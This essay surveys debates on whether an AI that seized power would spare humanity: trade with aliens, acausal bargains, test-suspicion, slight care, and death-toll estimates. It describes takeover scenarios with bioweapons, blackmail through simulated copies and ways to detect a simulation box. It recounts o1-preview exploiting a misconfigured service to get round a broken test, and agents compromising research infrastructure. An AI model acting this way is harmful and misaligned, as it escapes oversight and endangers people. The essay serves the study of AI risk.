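An AI might keep people alive because someone else wanted them, even if it had no use for them itself. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that aliens could offer an AI something in return for keeping humans alive. It also mentions acausal compensation, a bargain between parties who cannot communicate but can predict what each other will do. The post estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. These figures are guesses, and they also allow for the AI caring slightly about people.

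Yudkowsky is sceptical that people could buy their own survival. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77. Yudkowsky compares humans offering the AI something in return for sunlight to someone trying to sell Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault would have to value the biscuit that highly and be unable to get one for less elsewhere.

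Selling people to aliens avoids part of this objection, because only the AI could supply the original human beings. But an alien buyer might have many other uses for its resources, or be satisfied with records of humanity. It might also doubt that the people on offer had ever existed, since a superintelligence could invent a whole species with a plausible history. If buyers wanted only scans, the first buyer could sell copies, which would lower the price.

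In a detailed AI takeover scenario published in 2025, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Its robots scan the victims' brains and store the scans for future study or revival. According to a note in the scenario, arguably only a few people have died, because the scans exist. This would be some comfort only if someone eventually ran the scans and each revived person was the same person who had died.

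The scenario's AI also creates human-like creatures that are to people what corgis are to wolves. They sit in office-like settings and approve of everything the AI does, which satisfies some of its drives. So even an AI that wanted human company or approval might not keep the original humans.

In the scenario, the nearest aliens are probably at least about fifty million light years away. An offer would take at least fifty million years to reach them, and the reply would take as long again. Our species is only about 300,000 years old, so a living population would probably have evolved into a different species by the time anyone arrived to collect it. Scans would be much better suited to the wait, provided the AI kept correcting errors in the copies.

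Acausal bargains raise a different problem. Suppose that people are equally likely to keep control of their AI or to lose it. They might promise that, if they keep control, they will give a thousandth of their resources to an AI like the one that could have taken over, provided that it would have left them a billionth of its resources if they had lost. In advance, this could be a good deal for both sides. But an AI that has already taken over knows that the people won't be able to give it anything in return. It would keep its side only if it followed a decision theory that required it to honour bargains it would have wanted to make beforehand, and if it believed people could predict this well enough to make their offer depend on it.

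An AI could also use people as hostages. It might threaten to create thousands of copies of someone and torture them unless she, or someone who cared about her, did what it wanted. *Superintelligence 12* lists blackmail among the reasons Bostrom gives for an AI to simulate morally relevant creatures. Another is to make outsiders unsure whether they are in a simulation.

In one commenter's example, there are 63 billion simulated people and 7 billion apparently real ones, so someone who can't tell which kind they are should think it 90 per cent likely that they are simulated. An AI might exploit this by telling a general that it had made many exact copies of him and would hurt every copy that refused to surrender. The real general would have nothing to fear, but he couldn't be sure that he was the real one.

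### Behaving well in case of a test

The AI might also suspect that its developers, or some more powerful civilisation, had placed it in a simulated world to see how it treated people. If killing them meant failing the test, it might spare them even if it had no other use for them.

Suppose that passing the test would bring everything the AI wanted, failing would bring nothing, and sparing people would take a share *c* of its resources. It would also have to consider testers who wanted the opposite behaviour. If these two kinds of test have probabilities *p* and *q*, then, as a rough approximation, it should spare people when

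*p* − *q* > *c*

If the AI gave up only the sunlight that reaches Earth, which Yudkowsky puts at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, a difference in probability of about one in two billion between the two kinds of tester would be enough. Even a very sceptical AI might accept that there is such a difference, unless it thought that one kind was no more likely than the other.

An AI would probably lose more than this by keeping people, because they could build a rival AI while it waited and the Earth itself contains valuable material. The reasoning also allows for an enormous number of imaginary testers. One might reward an AI for preserving people, another for preserving beetles and a third for acting decisively. Trying to satisfy them all would leave an AI little time for anything else, but if it ignored every improbable tester, this argument would give it no reason to keep people. It could reasonably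 take its actual makers more seriously than the rest, since it would know that they existed and probably what they wanted.

In *Superintelligence 12*, one commenter suggests putting an AI inside many nested simulations, so that it could never tell when it had reached the real world and could safely turn on its makers. Another replies that the AI could test the physics, for example by looking at two facing mirrors, which show a long series of reflections in the real world but usually stop after a certain number in a simulation. A third points out that this works only if the AI knows what real physics looks like. An AI that had always been in a simulation might regard the missing reflections as normal.

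The AI's suspicion that it was being tested would protect people unusually well, because a tester might care how they were treated as well as whether a record of them survived. This protection would last only until the AI was sure that nobody was testing it. The AI might also move everyone into a comfortable enclosure that used very few resources and looked acceptable from outside.

### Why records usually suffice

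The table gives the least that each use seems to require. An AI might choose to keep more.

| Use | What it requires | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| Private memories | A scan of each person who has them | Until the AI has read them |
| Training data about people | Archives and a changing sample of people | While there are people to understand |
| Predicting people | Statistics, with scans of a few individuals | While people can affect the AI's plans |
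| Predicting other species | Records and a small sample | Until the AI has better evidence |
| General curiosity | Samples or simulations | Until something else is more interesting |
| Trade | Scans, or living people if the buyer insists | Until a sale or the end of hope for one |
| Blackmail | Running copies, or a believable threat | While there is someone to threaten |
| Passing a test | People whom a tester would consider well treated | While a test seems possible |

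Scans would serve several of these purposes at once. An AI that didn't know which purposes would matter could keep a complete set of scans and decide later, and storing them would take few of the resources available to a system with mature technology. The scans would also preserve the variety among minds, if the AI wanted it.

People might be safer before a superintelligent AI could scan them than afterward. Scanning is so expensive at current prices that a new superintelligence couldn't scan everyone. If it thought the information might be valuable, it would have a reason to keep people alive until it could afford to scan them. It would lose that reason once the scans were complete, and the scanning itself might be fatal.

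Being informative could also be worse for a person than being useless. An AI with no use for her might ignore her, or kill her once. An AI that wanted to know how people respond to fear might restart her scan thousands of times from the same saved moment, so that she never got used to what it did to her. She would not remember the earlier runs, but somebody would still have experienced each one. The employers Shulman describes would use the same method to keep their workers fresh. As *maximal curiousity is not useful* observes, a curious AI might want to study the effects of different methods of torture.

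The harm done by simulating people would depend partly on what the AI was studying. An AI studying traffic could use simulated drivers with no inner life, but an AI studying grief in detail might need someone who was actually grieving. It could also get reliable answers from a small number of people but run each of them many times, so one person might suffer far more than the people it had no reason to study.

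She could not end this herself, because her death in one run wouldn't affect the stored scan. The scan would also outlast any single owner, and a later one could use it to bring her back out of kindness or to restart the experiments out of cruelty.

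## Whether an AI might keep human minds for their own sake

An AI that wanted people only for their labour, their memories or the price they would fetch would stop wanting them once it had a better source. An AI that valued people for their own sake might keep them permanently. The last premise of the redundancy argument, that nothing else about the individual serves the AI's goals, rules this out.

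### What care would change

Parents spend years supporting children who do very little for the household. They don't have children for the chores, so they would find it odd to ask whether a machine could do those chores more efficiently. An AI that cared about people the way parents care about their children could agree that it had no use for them and still support them, because looking after them would be one of the things it wanted resources for.

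The interference argument also mostly fails if the AI cares about the uploads. Patients take up a hospital's beds and its staff's time, but this isn't interference, because the hospital exists to treat them. Likewise, a system that existed partly to give uploads good lives would consider the computing power they took up well used. Uploads could still cause trouble by meddling with the power supply, just as a patient could by changing another patient's medication. A caring host might therefore keep them away from its most important controls while letting them live largely as they liked.

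*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people could still make their own decisions in a world that a superintelligence controlled. Everyone obeys the laws of physics in every detail, yet physics doesn't coerce anyone's will. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because physics has no goals.

What the AI cares about also matters. If it wanted as much happiness as possible, the redundancy argument would apply again, with happiness as the function. If a mind designed to be content needed only a thousandth of an upload's computing power, the AI could delete one person and run a thousand contented strangers on the same hardware. A person would be safe from this kind of replacement only if the AI cared about her in particular, the way a mother who wouldn't swap her daughter for a happier girl does.

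A commenter on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) describes a weaker attitude that might also protect individuals, namely respect for the boundaries of any creature that matters morally. An AI with this attitude would have no reason to create people if none existed, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of those who did. Those people might get only a virtual world in a tiny corner of the universe.

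### The price of sparing humanity

An AI devoted to people would obviously keep them. The harder case is an AI with mostly alien goals that cares very slightly about people, perhaps as an accident of its training.

Soares argues that an AI that didn't care about people at all would kill everyone, because living things contain energy it could use and because people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival. He agrees that care would save us, as it has saved the horses that people keep for pleasure. But the AI would have to enjoy having people around more than anything else it could make from their atoms.

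In a reply to the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that the AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Sparing people would set the AI back mostly by delaying it. If AI systems built up industry as fast as they could, they would wreck the climate, and keeping the Earth habitable might slow them down by about a month. During that month, the expansion of the universe would carry a few distant galaxies out of their reach.

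A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people would happily spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, so one of them might well concern the civilisation that created it. An AI would gain so little by killing people that even a tiny preference for or against their survival could decide whether it does.

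Soares replied that his post was only about complete indifference, so the two partly agree. But Soares thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny amount, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* takes a view close to Christiano's and compares three ways of keeping people alive. Preserving the Earth would use the most resources, though probably less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually have. Keeping people's bodies alive in a shelter while the oceans boiled would use less, and keeping everyone only as uploads might use about a trillionth. An AI with very little concern for people might therefore upload them all to save resources. Greenblatt counts this as death for anyone who wouldn't accept it on reflection.

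### Why a low price may not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky compared Earth's sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune to answer people who think AI will leave the Earth alone simply because the Solar System is so big. He later explained that Arnault could easily spend $77 on a biscuit, but that whether he did would depend almost entirely on whether he wanted it and very little on his wealth. If Arnault spent $77 on one random thing after another, he would run out of money before buying three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that.

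This is right, but as Zack M. Davis complains in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, it doesn't answer Christiano, who gives reasons why an AI might want to spare people. Another commenter thinks a fairer comparison would be with someone whose company earned $77 a year until Arnault took it over. If the founder asked for $77 a year as a pension to avoid starving, the real Arnault would probably agree. Gwern, also a commenter, replies to a similar point by saying that humans aren't special enough to deserve such treatment, because every earlier AI model could ask for a planet too. People could say that they created the first AI, but this would help only if the superintelligence cared who had created it.

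An agent that cares slightly about something may also spend nothing on it. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. Unless she wants variety, she spends her whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside one per cent for apples.

Another reader illustrates this with an AI that loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it can use. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing them. But our galaxy has about a hundred billion stars, worth 100 trillion points. If sparing humanity delayed the AI enough that it lost one such galaxy, it would gain 12,500 times as much by killing everyone as it would lose, even if that galaxy were only a billionth of everything within its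 reach.

Greenblatt answers that by slight concern he means being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however much that is. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. One critic thinks this reflects a human failure to take large numbers seriously, and that a superintelligence probably wouldn't share it.

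The critic seems too confident. A person can refuse to commit murder for any sum of money and still understand how large the sum is. An AI could likewise have a rule against killing that didn't weaken as the rewards grew. But if its goals concerned only how the matter in the universe ended up, it would have no reason to treat atoms differently just because people were already using them. The same commenters disagree about which kind of goal training is likely to produce.

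They also disagree about whether to judge the resources needed to keep people alive as a share of the total or as an absolute amount. One commenter on Greenblatt's post assumes that advanced computers could perform at least 10³⁵ operations a second per kilogram and that a comfortable human life would tie up 100 times a person's weight in matter. On these assumptions, the matter supporting one person could instead do as much computation in a second as all of today's computers could do in about three billion years. Yet supporting eight billion people would take only about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass.

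### The price during a struggle

The low estimates mostly apply to an AI that has already won and has time to wait. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. A delay of a few days would hardly change the total they eventually controlled, but it might determine which system controlled most of it. A system that slowed down to protect the climate could lose everything to one that didn't. Even if all the rivals slightly preferred to spare people, they might do so only if they could make an agreement and trust one another to keep it.

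An impatient AI would face a similar problem even if it had no rivals. If it cared much less about the distant future than about next week, it could lose far more than a billionth of what it wanted by waiting a month. Greenblatt adds that such an AI would have less reason to seize power and might be more willing to accept a deal with people.

A relatively weak AI could kill people to gain control. It might carry out threats it had made, or have no other way to prevent resistance. One of Greenblatt's commenters thinks an AI only a little smarter than humanity would do best to release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without us. Greenblatt replies that people who stage coups often avoid bloodshed, but the comparison is rather weak because coup leaders usually want a population to rule. He also argues that an AI could build up power gradually. Killing people early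 would then provoke resistance, and killing them later would add little to its chances of gaining control. This argument is more convincing, at least if people let the AI take over their economies and armies first.

The danger people pose to the AI should fall as its lead grows. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to watch them closely enough to stop them from building a rival. Shulman, who largely agrees with Christiano, replies that even several superintelligent police officers per person would need few resources compared with keeping people alive. If so, the AI's slight concern for people would protect them best once it was secure, but many might die before then.

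### Concern for something other than actual people

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might still edit people to suit its own tastes. They compare it to the many people who want to preserve nature but, given the power, might eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children or anaesthetise insects that parasites eat alive.

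Even an AI that wanted people to be free and to get what they want could interpret that goal in many ways. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might decide that almost all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

In another of their examples, the AI scans everyone's brain, puts the uploads in a simulated world and leaves them alone. The first people to work out how to control the simulation then rule everyone else until the stars go out. Complete isolation would stop the uploads from interfering with the AI, but it wouldn't protect them from one another.

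Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI wouldn't care about people, so they don't offer these outcomes as predictions. An AI could also avoid several of them by asking people what they thought of the plan, and it would have a reason to ask if it wanted people to get what they want. Asking wouldn't always be enough, because people can agree to a series of small changes that lead to an outcome they would have refused at the start.

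The computer scientist Wei Dai suggests in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that an AI that picked up a trace of human kindness might also pick up a trace of the human enjoyment of power or of an enemy's suffering. He thinks he might prefer an AI that killed everyone to one that acted on such a mixture of desires.

### What today's AI systems show

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then reward them for helpful and considerate answers. The models' values are therefore unlikely to be a random sample from all possible values. Greenblatt thinks an AI might develop preferences about humans because humans feature so prominently in its training, though these preferences could be harmful.

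An AI's considerate behaviour is weak evidence of what a much more powerful system would do. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time needn't be 95 per cent nice. It might behave well because this is the best way to get what it wants from people, or because it has only ever had to choose between a few ordinary options. A superintelligence could remake the world, so it would have many options that its training never included.

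Yudkowsky uses a security test of OpenAI's model o1-preview to argue that AI systems won't be easygoing. The model had to break into a program and find a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test stopped the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control service, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. He argues that training an AI to solve hard problems also trains it to be this persistent, and that a persistent AI would not stop after taking a modest amount of sunlight.

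That test came before September 2024. In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own research infrastructure. Both cases are evidence that AI systems can pursue a task in ways their developers didn't intend. They are much weaker evidence about whether the systems care what happens to people, because a relentless doctor can also care deeply about her patients.

Asking a model about its values has limits too. The commenter who compared peaches and apples suggests that a slight preference might show up in a quick choice but disappear over a long plan, because the AI would have many chances to change its mind. If a model chose to preserve the Earth one time in ten, and preserving it took ten separate decisions at those odds, the model would carry out the plan once in ten billion attempts. A superintelligence would probably stick to a plan more reliably, but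 a questionnaire can't show which plan it would be.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a young AI's kind impulses would survive once it began to reflect on its values and modify itself. Bostrom's reasoning about goals gives some grounds for hope, since an agent with people's welfare among its final goals would have a reason to protect that goal. Such an agent might still change its mind about what counts as a person or as welfare.

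### How many people might survive

Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of humanity, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. This estimate is based on guesses about three causes.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid industrial growth | 15% | A 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| An active wish to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |
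| The takeover itself | 5% | A quarter of people die on average |

The last row assumes that industrial growth doesn't cause extinction. For the first row, Greenblatt starts with an 85 per cent chance that an AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive, including motivation from anything others might offer it in return. He thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that such a motivation wouldn't be enough, because the AI was impatient, was caught in a race or never got round to acting on it. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that a small motivation exists and is enough. He also sees a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motivation, which would lead the AI to devote over a thousandth of its resources to keeping people alive, and this improves the odds a little.

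The reader who invented the points system has similar intuitions but puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at 10 to 15 per cent at most. Most of that comes from possible dealings with aliens, and only about one percentage point comes from preferences the AI learned in training. Christiano thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill billions. Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone's death is overwhelmingly more likely than survival, although they explain in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that they didn't mean their book's title to express complete certainty.

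These are all personal judgements, and they can change quickly. One commenter on Soares's post lowered their estimate of the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people from 50 per cent to about 20 per cent. The estimates also measure different things. Greenblatt doesn't count an upload as a death if the person consents, while Soares says that most people he meets don't believe an upload would be them.

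### A future without separate people

An AI could also keep human minds without keeping them separate. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander asks what would make AI an acceptable successor to humanity, and one of his conditions is that there clearly be many distinct individuals. Millions of copies of GPT already run at once, but he isn't sure that a society of them would be more like a nation than a hive mind. He also wonders whether art comes mostly from people wanting to impress one another. If it does, minds with a different relationship to individuality might not make art.

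Some prominent technologists care less about who comes after us. Alexander recounts that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote AI pioneer Richard Sutton, who finds it arrogant to think our form of life should last forever.

Yudkowsky and Soares would also welcome successors with bodies, minds and values very different from ours. They object to a future in which a single system takes over the universe and prevents any other kind of mind from arising. Soares imagines such a system filling whole galaxies with elaborate puppet shows, each one different. Nobody watches them, because the system has no feelings and has killed everyone who had them.

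A conscious hive mind would be a harder case, because it could experience happiness. If only total happiness matters, one vast happy mind could be as good as eight billion small ones. But friendship and good arguments need at least two people. A mind that had absorbed all of humanity would have no one left to befriend, even though it would remember billions of friendships. An AI that valued such relationships for their own sake would have a reason to keep people separate, even if they worked better merged.

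An AI might also value people's freedom, and some people might want to merge. Alexander's essay suggests that it matters whether the AI uses force. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill humanity and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and are presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, but he would still want humanity to fight them off, because people have a right to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI didn't use force. By that standard, Albert and Bob do nothing wrong if they choose to become one mind, but an AI that merged them against their will would wrong them both, even if the resulting mind were exactly the same.
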